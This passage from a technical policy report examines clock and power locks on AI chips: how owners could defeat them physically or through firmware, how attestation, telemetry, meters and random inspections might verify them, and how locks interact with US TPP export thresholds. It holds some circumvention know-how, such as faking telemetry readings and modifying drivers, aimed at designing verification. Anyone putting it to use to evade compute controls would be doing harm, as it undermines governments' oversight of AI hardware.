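An owner with physical access to the board can attack the lock without changing the firmware, by altering the surrounding hardware or opening the chip itself. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* warns that sophisticated physical attacks could defeat firmware mechanisms that have a single point of failure. Ansari quotes a RAND report's finding that existing security features on high-end GPUs "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Those features were designed for shared cloud computers. They can protect a customer's data even from the hardware's owner, but their designers generally treat sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope.

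A limit that relies on components outside the chip is easier to physically tamper with than one that relies only on circuits inside it. A reviewer should therefore ask where the hardware measures each quantity the lock controls. The clock-counting circuit in the sample specification is harder to tamper with if its reference clock is also inside the chip.

Somebody has to repeat a physical alteration on each board. The important exception is an attack on one chip that reveals a secret shared by all the others. A chip that checks signatures needs only the public half of the signing key, so opening it doesn't reveal the private half. But a chip that signs reports has to contain a private key, so each chip should have its own, as each H100 does.

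The maker can't reverse a change to the board with an update, and the chip's signed report may look normal because the firmware hasn't changed. Evidence of the change is more likely to be on the hardware.

### Parts that the lock never covered

A lock can work as designed and still let through what its designers wanted to stop. NVIDIA's limiter slowed mining of Ethereum and some closely related currencies, but PC Gamer noted that miners could mine others at full speed. NVIDIA never applied the limiter to the RTX 3090, which it considered too expensive to attract miners, according to TechRadar. Intel's multiplier lock also left a gap, because owners could still overclock by raising the bus speed. On an AI chip, the gap might be a number format that the specification doesn't list.

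An owner can benefit from such a gap without attacking the lock, so there is no tampering to detect. Every signed report is true, and the owner may not be breaking any rule. The maker can sometimes add the missing limit in a later release, if the hardware allows it and owners install the update. The main way to find the gap beforehand is to test a sample chip on the work the regulator cares about and compare its speed with the intended maximum.

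| Kind of failure | Does one success spread? | Can the maker repair it remotely? | What sign does it leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's mistake | Yes, to every chip that accepts the release | Only where owners install a newer release and advance the counter | The release's number and hash |
| Lost signing key | Yes, to every chip that trusts the key | Only on chips that receive the revocation | A hash missing from the approved list |
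| Lost source code | No, but it helps attackers find other flaws | No | Often a known theft |
| Flaw in the signature check | Usually, to every chip with the flaw | Yes in updatable firmware, no in the boot ROM | Possibly none |
| Physical alteration | No, unless it reveals a shared secret | No | Marks on the board or chip; higher power draw |
| Part never covered | Yes, from the first day | Sometimes, with a new limit | None, except speed on the uncovered work |

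### Commercial, non-state and state adversaries

Ansari argues that calling hardware "tamper-proof" or not is too crude, and sorts adversaries into three tiers.

**Commercial actors** want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties. Ansari expects them mostly to modify firmware, exploit flaws in its logic or restructure their work so it looks like something else. Existing techniques such as signed firmware can in principle address these attacks, if the maker implements them properly.

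**Well-resourced non-state actors** work in countries that tolerate them. They can use commercially available equipment to extract secrets from a chip or induce errors in its checks, though only on selected chips. Ansari doubts that very small security circuits can withstand these attacks. The proposal to scatter thousands of off-switches across a chip allows about 40,000 transistors for each, which Ansari thinks leaves little room for the protections found in smartcards and payment terminals.

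**States** have laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits or reverse-engineer the whole design. Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about a state inserting a backdoor during design, packaging or manufacture. A backdoor would affect an entire production run, so it is one of the failures that spread.

For the commercial and non-state tiers, Ansari's standard is that circumvention should cost more than compliance. This can be hard to achieve when a lock cuts speed sharply. If a lock halves a chip's speed, removing it is worth about as much as a second chip to an owner with compute-bound work. For a chip that costs $12,000, like the A100 in the earlier example, a physical bypass at $2,000 per board would be worth buying unless the owner also risked a large penalty. An owner who can't buy more chips at any price would pay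 more for the bypass.

The mining limiter may be a poor guide to how an export-control lock would fail, because NVIDIA designed it to make gaming cards less attractive to miners, not to resist a state. A maker designing a lock for export control could use dedicated security circuits and a second signatory. But a state can also spend far more than a hobbyist. Miners regained much of the lost speed within six months of the RTX 3060's launch for a few dollars per card per day, and a government that can't otherwise get enough AI chips has a much stronger motive.

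A limiter aimed at consumers shows little about how well the best hardware would resist attack by a laboratory. But the failure of March 2021 required no attacker, and better circuits wouldn't have prevented it. A state would get the most from its budget through a single attack that works on every chip, such as stealing a key, bribing an employee or finding a flaw in the boot ROM. Reviewers should probably worry about those attacks before they worry about someone cutting chips open one at a time.

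### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof hardware

Since no chip can withstand attacks by every state laboratory, Ansari proposes a different standard for that tier. A government's attack on chips in its own territory should leave evidence that inspectors can find later. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which tracks declared nuclear material and inspects sites but can't physically stop a government from diverting the material. Governments comply partly because they expect inspectors to notice a diversion.

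The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, suggested starting with licences in firmware and then making chips tamper-evident, which could be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible. Fully tamper-proof chips would come later and reduce the need for inspections. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) puts more weight on preventing tampering and calls robust anti-tamper techniques essential against well-resourced actors, potentially including states.

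A little arithmetic supports the case for evidence. Suppose an owner has altered a fraction p of a large fleet, and an inspector examines n chips at random. The chance of finding at least one altered chip is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the owner has altered 5% of the chips, an inspector who samples 60 chips has a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the owner has altered only 1%, the inspector needs a sample of about 300 for the same chance. But if the lock halves each chip's speed, altering 1% of the chips raises the fleet's total compute by only about 1%.

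The calculation holds only if the inspector chooses the sample, knows about every chip and can recognise an altered one, and if discovery has consequences. None of these conditions is met for smuggled chips in an undeclared building. Nobody will look at their seals or coatings, so the lock itself has to resist removal. Tamper-evidence therefore suits a treaty between governments, or a licensed data centre that accepts visits, better than it suits export controls on a hostile buyer.

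### What an owner gains from a broken lock

Breaking a lock only restores the performance that the maker designed the chip to have. If the lock cut clock speed by 20%, breaking it makes compute-bound work 25% faster. If it cut clock speed by 50%, breaking it makes that work twice as fast. Work limited by memory access gains much less.

Above the original top speed, power use rises faster than clock speed. The idealised 700 W chip would need about 900 W to run 10% above its top clock and about 1,140 W to run 20% above. All of that power turns into heat, and better cooling can remove only so much. The board's power circuits and the server's power supply also have maximum ratings.

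These bounds can be much tighter if the maker designs the locked product for low power. In the sample specification, the ceiling is 1,000 MHz on a chip capable of 2,000 MHz, and the backup power limit is 350 W. If the maker ships that chip on a board whose power circuits and cooler can handle only 350 W, an owner who breaks both limits could sustain about 1,500 MHz on the idealised chip, a gain of 50% instead of 100%. A determined owner could build new boards and coolers, but would have to do so for every chip.

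The building's power supply also limits how fast unlocked chips can run. At half its top clock speed, the idealised chip draws 175 W, so 10,000 of them need 1.75 megawatts, compared with 7 megawatts at full speed, before counting cooling and other equipment. The ratio would be smaller for real chips because their voltage can't keep falling as the clock slows. Still, a site planned around locked chips may not have the power to run them unlocked, and an electricity supplier can see a sudden rise in consumption.

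Owners who unlock a chip may not want to run it at full speed. Wuebbling wrote that NVIDIA gave its mining processors a lower peak voltage and frequency because this made mining more power-efficient. AI companies face the same trade-off between speed and efficiency, so an owner with a large electricity bill might run an unlocked chip somewhat below its maximum. An owner short of chips would run it at full speed and accept the wasted power.

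Reliability is the least predictable limit on what an owner can gain by breaking the lock. An owner who uses up the maker's safety margin risks wrong results and a shorter working life for the chip. In a training job across thousands of GPUs, one faulty chip can interrupt or corrupt the work of the rest. A maker could increase these risks by using chips that failed at full speed for the locked product, as Intel did with its 75 MHz Pentium. But Intel later sold good chips under that label too, and a buyer of locked GPUs could also get good ones. Permanently disabling some processor blocks sets a more dependable limit, because those blocks stay disabled even if the owner breaks the clock ceiling.

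## Checking from outside that the limit holds

An outside inspector can't establish a GPU's top speed by timing it, because the test shows only that the chip can run at least as fast as it did during the test. If the GPU finishes a test program at a rate that corresponds to 1,000 MHz, the owner could have chosen that clock speed with an ordinary driver setting and could raise it after the inspector leaves.

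A speed test can prove that an owner has broken a limit, but not that the owner has kept to it, because software could lower the clock whenever it recognised a test. Surprise tests help little, since the clock can change many times a second. Tests work better when the owner can't tell them from ordinary jobs. For example, a regulator could rent GPUs from a cloud company through an ordinary customer account and time normal work on them. The company would have to slow all its customers to be sure of slowing the regulator, though it could still keep some unlocked chips for its own use.

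Evidence from an owner's output has the same weakness. Suppose DeepSeek had claimed to train V3 on 2,048 chips that each met the sample specification's cap of 500 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Finishing in 54 days would have required 77% utilisation, which is high but possible. With 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for most of the work, 39% would have been enough. An inspector who saw only the finished model and the training time couldn't tell whether the chips were locked.

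### The attestation exchange

With attestation, the inspector doesn't have to trust the owner's computer, because the GPU signs its answer with a key that the owner doesn't have. The owner's machine can carry the messages but can't alter them without invalidating the signature. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the exchange on an H100 by intercepting calls within NVIDIA's software. The verifier, the program that does the checking, proceeds roughly as follows:

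1. It generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The GPU has to include this number in its report, so the owner can't record a good report and replay it later.
2. It collects five certificates, which are signed statements linking the GPU's keys to NVIDIA. The verifier supplies its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, in case a compromised driver offers a false one, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
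3. It requests the report and checks the signature. The GPU derives the signing key from the secret in its fuses and from measurements of its firmware.
4. It reads the report's contents. There are 64 records, each with a hash of some component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The report also identifies the versions of the driver and the board's BIOS.
5. It downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of correct hashes for those versions and compares them with the records. A single mismatch means that the GPU fails.

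Anyone can get the correct hashes from a public web service described in *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API*, a page on the wiki of the IETF, an internet standards body. An inspector can therefore make the comparison on their own computer, although the reference values still come from NVIDIA.

### Whether the report covers the limit

NVIDIA's public documentation only partly settles whether those 64 records cover the firmware that holds a clock or power limit. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the GPU signs measurements of the board's BIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads. A maker would probably put a lock in one of those places. But the records in the reference files have numbers instead of descriptive names, so an outsider can't tell which one covers the table of clocks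 and voltages, or whether any does.

The evidence for fuses is better. NVIDIA repairs certain Hopper GPUs by burning fuses that permanently turn off faulty memory channels. The repair changes the GPU's measurements, and repaired GPUs could fail attestation with several older driver versions until NVIDIA corrected this in a later one. At least some fuse changes therefore appear in the attestation report, which is encouraging for a lock that uses fuses. But an honest owner can also fail the check, so an inspector should examine the chip before accusing anyone.

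The attestation report doesn't include the clock or power limit. Neither appears in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists what the company's verification software returns, including the GPU's model and unique identifier, its driver and BIOS versions, whether secure boot and debugging are on, and whether the measurements match the expected values. The maker therefore has to state in writing that a firmware release with a particular hash enforces the 1,000 MHz limit. The inspector can test that release on sample chips, then use attestation to confirm that other chips are running it.

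A pass from NVIDIA's own verifier shows that the firmware is genuine, but an older release without the limit is genuine too. The inspector therefore also has to compare the version and hashes with the regulator's approved list. NVIDIA lists no claim for the rollback counter, so a pass doesn't rule out a later return to an older release. This is why the signed report in the sample specification includes the counter value.

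Attestation can't show that a limit in the driver is still in place. A forum user modified the NVIDIA driver's kernel module and found that the GPU still passed attestation. A reply in the thread confirmed that NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check the kernel driver directly.

### The clock that the circuits receive

Attestation identifies a chip's firmware, but the firmware only requests a clock frequency, and hardware circuits generate the clock. A chip with approved firmware could still run faster than the limit if someone has altered those circuits or if an undocumented register lets the owner change the frequency.

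To rule this out, the chip could sign a count of its actual clock cycles. Suppose an inspector requests two counts, each with a new nonce, 100 seconds apart by the inspector's own clock. At 1,000 MHz, the count should rise by 100 billion. If network delays make the interval uncertain by a tenth of a second, the error in the measured clock speed is only 0.1%.

Two readings of the chip's cycle count taken 100 seconds apart amount to another speed test, which the owner can pass by slowing the chip in between. A count that nobody can reset is more useful because it covers the whole period between inspections. Over 90 days, a chip that stays at or below 1,000 MHz adds at most 7.8 quadrillion cycles. That total limits only the average speed, so a chip that idled at 345 MHz for half the period could run at 1,655 MHz for the other half and still pass. The chip should therefore also record and sign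 the highest count in any short period since the last inspection. The circuit in the sample specification already counts cycles every 10 milliseconds, so it would need little more than storage for the maximum.

NVIDIA's list of claims does not include such a count. Ansari cites a RAND analysis that found counters on the H100 for operations, memory accesses and power, and suggests adapting them for domestic regulation when cloud companies cooperate. Ansari considers them the weakest of three designs for metering computation when the owner is hostile, because NVIDIA built them for debugging and they are accessible through firmware.

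Signed counts and signed firmware reports both depend on the chip's keys staying secret. Physical attacks published in 2025 undermined some attestation systems. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that closely guarded data centres resist such attacks better, but guards employed by the chips' owner offer an inspector little protection.

### Fleet Intelligence

An inspector can use telemetry, a continuous stream of readings from the machines, to learn more about what happens between visits. NVIDIA runs a telemetry service called Fleet Intelligence. When NVIDIA introduced it in 2025, the service was optional, and the company stressed that its GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

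On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced an expansion of its export-compliance programmes that will require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, the purpose is to verify the identity and location of chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US office that administers export controls. At the time, the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, not many more than the 83,000 that Meta deployed at its 150-megawatt site.

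The service depends on an agent, a small program that runs on the owner's server. NVIDIA (2026) says the agent's readings include clock speed, power, temperature, utilisation and memory. The agent can't change the server's configuration. It sends its readings to a cloud service that NVIDIA manages, where customers can see their fleets and download reports. Integrity checks run daily or on demand. In each check, the GPU signs its measurements, and another NVIDIA service compares them with reference values and returns a pass or fail.

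The integrity checks aren't available for many chips already in use. According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* guide, Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell and newer generations. The service still collects readings from Hopper GPUs such as the H100 and H200, but without attestation.

The location feature measures how long messages take to travel between the GPU and NVIDIA's servers, an NVIDIA official told reporters before its release, according to TRT World. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond shows that the GPU is within 150 km of the server. A slow reply doesn't show that the GPU is far away, because the network may be congested. Location checks therefore also give conclusive evidence in only one direction, but here an honest owner can provide that evidence with a fast reply.

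Clock readings from Fleet Intelligence would be weak evidence against an owner who wanted to hide an unlocked chip. The owner administers the server and can replace both the driver and the agent, whose source code is public. NVIDIA describes signatures on the integrity measurements, but not on the clock readings. An owner could send a plausible history of 1,000 MHz readings from a chip that had been running at 2,000 MHz. A regulator could better use the readings to find honest mistakes, such as a server with the wrong firmware.

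The November requirement covers where chips are, not how fast they run. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that NVIDIA will also check customers' sites after delivery to confirm the chips are still there. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says that NVIDIA hasn't disclosed any enforcement procedure or penalties. A government that relied on the service for speed limits would also have to trust NVIDIA to run it honestly. China seems unlikely to accept this, as its cybersecurity regulator has already questioned NVIDIA about whether location features could act as backdoors. NVIDIA firmly denies that they could.

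### Power meters

A meter on the electricity supply doesn't depend on the GPU's firmware or the owner's software, and an inspector can install it outside the server or even outside the building. But the same power draw can correspond to very different amounts of computing.

A site with 10,000 of the idealised 700 W chips draws 1.75 megawatts if all of them run at half their top clock, and does as much arithmetic as 5,000 chips at full speed. It also draws 1.75 megawatts if 1,250 chips run at full speed while the other 8,750 idle at 100 W each, but then it does only a quarter as much arithmetic. A meter on the building would give the same reading in both cases, although the second requires unlocked chips.

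The amount of computing a site gets from its power also depends on the type of chip and the number format. Based on Meta's projection and the chips' rated power, a GB200 does about 46% more work per watt than an H100. A meter can't detect whether a program is using shorter numbers to get more operations out of each cycle. An inspector can still calculate a rough upper bound on a site's operations from its power draw if they know the most efficient chip and format in use.

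Meters are better at finding large sites and sudden changes. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. Ansari considers power monitoring ready for this kind of coarse detection, but on its own it can't distinguish AI training from climate modeling or other scientific computing. Ansari also found no published study of how often it would raise a false alarm.

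Classifiers that combined power with network traffic, processor use and memory bandwidth recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Researchers haven't systematically tested them on owners who disguise their work, and their accuracy falls when a training job is split among several cloud companies. Identifying a job as AI training also doesn't reveal the clock speed it runs at.

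A meter also has to be close to the chips to detect a small breach. If the owner unlocked 1% of the 10,000 chips and ran them at full speed, the site would draw about 53 kilowatts more, an increase of 3%, which ordinary variation could hide. A meter on each board would show those 100 chips drawing 700 W instead of 175 W. The increase would also stand out in a rack's total power draw, even if the rack held only a few of the unlocked chips.

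### Random physical inspection

Physical inspection can find altered boards that send normal signed reports. Inspectors can't take apart every GPU in a large fleet, so they have to choose some at random. Rearranging the earlier sampling formula gives the number of checks, n, needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If 1% of the chips have been altered, an inspector needs to check 299 at random for a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. If 5% have been altered, 59 checks are enough. Fleet size hardly matters when the fleet is large, so 299 checks work about as well for 100,000 chips as for 10,000. For a fleet of 1,000 with 1% altered, the number falls to about 258 because the inspector doesn't check the same chip twice.

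The right value of p depends on how much extra computing the inspector can tolerate and how deeply the lock cuts each chip's performance. Suppose the inspector wants a 95% chance of catching any owner who has raised a fleet's total compute by 10% on compute-bound work. With a deeper cut, each unlocked chip gains more compute, so the owner needs to unlock fewer chips and the inspector has to check more of the fleet to find one.

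| Cut made by the lock | Speed of an unlocked chip, compared with a locked one | Share of chips altered to gain 10% | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 40% | 6 |
| 50% | 2 times | 10% | 29 |
| 90% | 10 times | 1.1% | 269 |

These figures assume that the inspector recognises every altered chip in the sample. If a typical examination detects only half of them, a fleet with 1% of its chips altered requires 598 checks instead of 299. If the alteration leaves no sign that the inspector knows how to look for, even checking every chip will not reveal it.

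Each check should therefore go beyond looking at the board. The inspector can confirm the chip's identifier, examine its seals and use their own equipment to request a signed report. A few chips should also go to a laboratory, where engineers can provide ample power and cooling and try to exceed the ceiling. This partly overcomes the weakness of speed tests, because the owner no longer controls the machine. The laboratory test can still miss an unlocking method that the engineers don't know about.

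### An added processor inside an enclosure

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a hardware design, called FlexHEG, that would close many of these gaps. It has two main parts. A guarantee processor, a small computer attached to the AI chip, monitors how the chip is used and checks whether that use follows agreed rules. A secure enclosure around the hardware reveals or responds to tampering.

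The guarantee processor would have its own accurate timekeeping and signing keys, so it could keep a signed record of the AI chip's clock speed if it had a trustworthy measurement of it. Current NVIDIA chips don't provide such a record. The processor's design would be open source, so states that don't trust the chip maker could examine it. It could also control whether the AI chip can run, and it would accept new rules only if enough of the agreed parties approved them.

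In the "interlock" version, all data going to and from the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. Engineers could build this by modifying the network interface, which connects the chip to other chips. The processor could then count the operations in a training job without trusting the AI chip's internal firmware. A regulator who wanted to limit total compute might prefer this count to a clock ceiling, because the count measures compute itself.

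A tamper-evident enclosure is enough for checking past behaviour if inspectors visit. An owner who wants to make a credible promise about future behaviour needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, which permanently disables the chip when it detects an intrusion. With a tamper-evident enclosure, the owner could break it open and accept being found out.

The location of the guarantee processor affects both its security and how quickly it can be deployed. Building it into the AI chip gives the best protection but requires the chip maker's help. The FlexHEG report estimates that such chips would take 1 to 4 years to develop and another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI work. If a maker began at the start of 2027, this would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. Retrofitting the processor to existing servers should be faster, but an attacker could more easily separate it from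 the AI chip. Using firmware on existing chips would be fastest, but the firmware would rely on those chips' limited physical security and be harder for outsiders to audit.

The FlexHEG report, published in April 2025, set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the hardware to go into the data centres planned for the following years. That now looks optimistic, because a year later Ansari still classed on-chip metering as needing research and development, and cited an assessment that no working prototypes existed. Nobody had published a measurement of how much the interlock design would slow an AI chip by handling all its data. The FlexHEG report's rough guess is that AI developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical conditions, 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% if there were high-level support.

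### A checking procedure for two distrustful states

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues examine how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements. They call the state being checked the prover and the state checking it the verifier, and in many agreements each state is both. They judge that states can't verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes combines special-purpose verification hardware in data centres with a jointly verified data centre, which would run checks without revealing either side's secrets.

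A clock limit should be easier to verify than most rules about AI, because the inspecting state doesn't need to know what the chips are computing. It needs only their identity, firmware and speed. Two states could combine the available checks as follows:

1. **Declare the chips.** Each state gives the other a list of its data centres and the unique identifier of every locked chip. The maker states how many it has produced and where it delivered them.
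2. **Test the design together.** Both states draw chips at random from the delivered stock and try to exceed the ceiling in their own laboratories. Each also examines the firmware and signs the releases it approves.
3. **Seal the boards.** Inspectors apply tamper-evident seals and photograph them, or use tamper-evident enclosures once these are ready.
4. **Attest every chip at unpredictable times.** The inspecting state chooses the nonces. A small verification computer, which both states have examined, compares each report with the approved list and passes on only the chip's identifier and the result. Where the hardware allows, the chip also signs its rollback counter, its cycle count and its highest recorded clock speed.
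5. **Meter the electricity.** Jointly installed meters on each rack raise an alarm when consumption exceeds what the locked chips should need.
6. **Visit at short notice.** Both states contribute random numbers to the choice of chips, so neither can steer it. The inspectors examine enough boards to find the smallest breach that matters, and take a few to a laboratory.
7. **Look for undeclared sites.** Each state uses satellite images, infrared sensing and its own intelligence to look for large power supplies and unexplained heat.
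8. **Investigate failures by an agreed deadline.** The owner disconnects a chip that fails, and both sides examine it. Refusing access counts as a breach.

The states could begin with declarations, joint tests, simple seals, rack meters and site visits, which all use existing technology. Recent NVIDIA GPUs also support firmware attestation, though the states would have to build the verification computer and agree on whose reference values to use. Signed records of clock speed would require at least new firmware, and probably new circuits to withstand tampering by a state.

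Harack and colleagues recommend combining tools because each one is imperfect. If three independent checks each have a 50% chance of detecting a breach, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. The gain is smaller if the same action can defeat several of them. A stolen signing key could make attestation and signed cycle counts unreliable on every chip at once, but it wouldn't change the reading on a rack's power meter. Telemetry and attestation might also both depend on software that the owner controls, so the procedure uses a separate verification computer.

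Undeclared chips are the most serious gap. They send no reports, and inspectors can't include them in a random sample. If they are spread across small buildings, their power use may also go unnoticed. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, so small data centres would need checking too. The maker's production and delivery records are then the best way to find out how many chips are missing, and a state that distrusts the maker will want to audit those records at the factory.

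## Using a clock lock to stay under an export threshold

US export rules for AI chips depend mainly on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's peak arithmetic rate. That rate is proportional to clock speed, so a chipmaker can calculate the speed at which a chip drops below a threshold and lock the chip at that speed. It is much less clear whether the law would treat the locked chip as below the threshold.

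### How the rules define TPP

The definition is in the technical notes to classification 3A090, the entry for AI chips on the US control list. The version in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-adds per second, in trillions, and the factor of 2 converts multiply-adds to operations. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. The maker adds up the results for all the processing units on the chip. If the chip handles several number formats, its TPP is the highest value among them. TPP excludes rates that depend on skipping zeros.

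The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. On 8-bit integers the rate doubles and the bit length halves, which gives 4,992 again. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers therefore doesn't change the chip's TPP, which avoids a problem with limits stated in plain operations per second.

The clock at which a chip reaches a threshold equals its advertised clock times the threshold, divided by its TPP. An A100 reaches a TPP of 4,800 at about 1,356 MHz, 4% below its advertised 1,410 MHz.

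The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) introduced the current thresholds, which combine TPP with performance density. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. BIS added it to stop buyers from combining many small chips that each stay under the TPP limit.

| Part of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4,800 or more | Any |
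| a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A chip not designed or marketed for data centres is exempt from the entry if its TPP is below 4,800. If its TPP is 4,800 or above, an exporter can still send it to China under a licence exception, but must notify BIS first. The same exception covers data-centre chips in part b.

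A clock lock lowers TPP and performance density together, because the silicon area stays the same. For an A100, with about 826 square millimetres of silicon, a ceiling of 1,355 MHz would give a TPP just under 4,800 and a performance density of about 5.8. On paper, this 4% cut in clock speed would move the chip from part a to part b, so the exporter could notify BIS instead of applying for a licence. Approval would not be certain, because BIS can use the notification to assess the risk.

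Removing a modern data-centre chip from the entry altogether requires a far deeper cut in clock speed. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,830 at 1,830 MHz and about 814 square millimetres of silicon. Its TPP would have to fall below 2,400, which would require a clock of about 277 MHz. The H200, which has the same processor design, supports no clock slower than 345 MHz. A clock lock alone is therefore not enough, and the maker would also have to disable processor blocks or reduce the work done per cycle.

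### Which clock counts

Under the technical note, the manufacturer must calculate MacTOPS at the "maximum value theoretically possible", which is assumed to be the highest value it claims in its "annual or brochure" ("annual" is presumably a misprint for "manual"). The note doesn't specify a clock frequency, or whether a capability counts if it exists in the silicon but firmware has disabled it.

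A strict regulator could argue that "theoretically possible" covers any speed the silicon can reach, including speeds that firmware blocks, so a lock would not help a chip stay under the threshold. A manufacturer could reply that the next sentence refers to its own published figure, so the advertised clock is the one that counts. But an assumption based on a brochure may not protect a manufacturer whose chips plainly run faster than the brochure claims.

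The H100's TPP depends on the clock speed used to calculate it. NVIDIA's advertised rate of 989 trillion operations per second corresponds to 1,830 MHz and gives a TPP of 15,830. At the chip's highest clock setting, 1,980 MHz, the TPP would be about 17,130.

The original rule of October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), explicitly addressed reprogramming, but for data transfer rates rather than clock speeds. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), it covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" a total transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more to and from other chips. A chip capable of that rate but set to a lower one would still have been covered if software could raise the rate again.

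NVIDIA designed the A800, a version of the A100 for China, to meet that test. It cut the speed of the links between GPUs from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and kept the peak arithmetic rate the same. In November 2022 the company told Reuters that the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". NVIDIA didn't explain in the statement whether fuses, firmware or something else enforced the limit, so outsiders had little basis for judging the claim.

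The 2023 revision replaced the transfer-rate test with TPP and performance density, and the new thresholds omit the words "programmable to have." A manufacturer could argue that BIS knew how to cover reprogrammable capability and chose not to for TPP. BIS could reply that "maximum value theoretically possible" is already broad enough to cover it. Neither argument is conclusive, and a manufacturer that depends on the answer should request an advisory opinion from BIS before shipping.

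A clearer rule could define a chip's peak rate at the highest clock it can reach with any firmware it will accept. A limit in the driver would then not lower the peak rate. A limit in signed firmware would lower it if rollback protection blocked earlier, faster releases, and a limit fixed by fuses and enforced by a circuit would lower it whatever firmware the chip ran.

The TPP formula doesn't include power. A power limit may lower the speed a chip sustains, but it doesn't lower the theoretical peak unless the maker also lowers the top clock. In April 2024, The Register reported that Intel planned versions of its Gaudi 3 accelerator for China rated at 450 W, half the 900 W of the standard module. The standard Gaudi 3 performs about 1,835 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of roughly 29,000. If halving the power left it with 75% of its speed, like the idealised 700 W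 chip, its TPP would still be about 22,000. To get below even 4,800, Intel would have had to cut the peak rate by five-sixths, so a lower power rating can't have been the only change.

### The RTX 4090 D

The best-known attempt to fit just under the 4,800 threshold is the RTX 4090 D, a gaming card that NVIDIA launched in China in December 2023. The ordinary RTX 4090 has 128 processor blocks and an advertised clock of 2,520 MHz, and performs about 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore about 5,285. The D version has 114 blocks at the same clock:

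5,285 × 114 / 128 ≈ 4,707

That is 2% below the threshold. At about 2,570 MHz, only 50 MHz above its advertised clock, the D version would reach 4,800.

The card's speed keeps it outside the entry only because NVIDIA doesn't design or market it for data centres. Its chip measures about 609 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 7.7, well above the 5.92 in part a. If NVIDIA sold a data-centre card with the same chip and all 128 blocks, it would have to lock the clock at about 930 MHz to stay outside the entry.

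NVIDIA could instead have kept all 128 blocks in the gaming card and locked the clock just below 2,289 MHz. The advertised TPP would have stayed under the same threshold, but an owner who broke the lock would have had a complete RTX 4090. Because the actual card has 14 blocks disabled, its owner would need a higher clock to make up for the missing hardware.

The RTX 4090 D can be overclocked to match an ordinary 4090 fairly easily. HKEPC, a Hong Kong hardware site, found that board makers couldn't ship the card with a raised clock but buyers could raise it themselves, although reports around the launch had said the card wouldn't allow overclocking. HKEPC's tuned card matched an ordinary 4090. To match the ordinary card's peak rate exactly, the D version's 114 processing blocks need a clock of about 2,829 MHz, 12% above the advertised speed.

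The chip design can go beyond that. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 Is The First Gaming Graphics Card To Deliver* describes an ordinary 4090 that reached 3,150 MHz. The testers first raised the power and temperature limits to their maximum, then found that power still limited the card and increased the core voltage. The card drew up to 547 W. A 4090 D at that clock would have a TPP of about 5,880, nearly a quarter over the threshold.

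These results show that the advertised clock of the RTX 4090 D isn't a lock in the sense used here. They also suggest that the US government didn't count every clock speed an owner could reach. If it had, the card would have been over the limit from its first day, yet NVIDIA sold it openly and said it had consulted the government extensively while developing it. This evidence is indirect, though, since the government may have tolerated a gaming card for reasons that wouldn't extend to a data-centre chip.

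### The RTX 5090 D

For the next generation, NVIDIA instead gave the RTX 5090 D almost the same listed specifications as the ordinary RTX 5090 but a lower AI rating. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090D overclocked to 3.4 GHz consumes 1,000W* lists the rating as 2,375 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, compared with 3,352 trillion for the ordinary card.

Those figures include the gain from skipping zeros, so the TPP calculation uses half of each. The ordinary card has a TPP of 1,676 × 4 ≈ 6,700, and the D version has 1,187.5 × 4 = 4,750. NVIDIA left a margin of about 1% below the threshold.

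| Reported restriction on the RTX 5090 D | Status |
|---|---|
| AI rating of 2,375 trillion operations per second | Confirmed by NVIDIA's published specification |
| The driver enforces the lower AI rate | Press report |
| The driver also limits cryptocurrency mining | Press report |

If the driver enforces the AI limit, the limit is more like the mining limiter than a clock ceiling, and the owner may be able to remove it.

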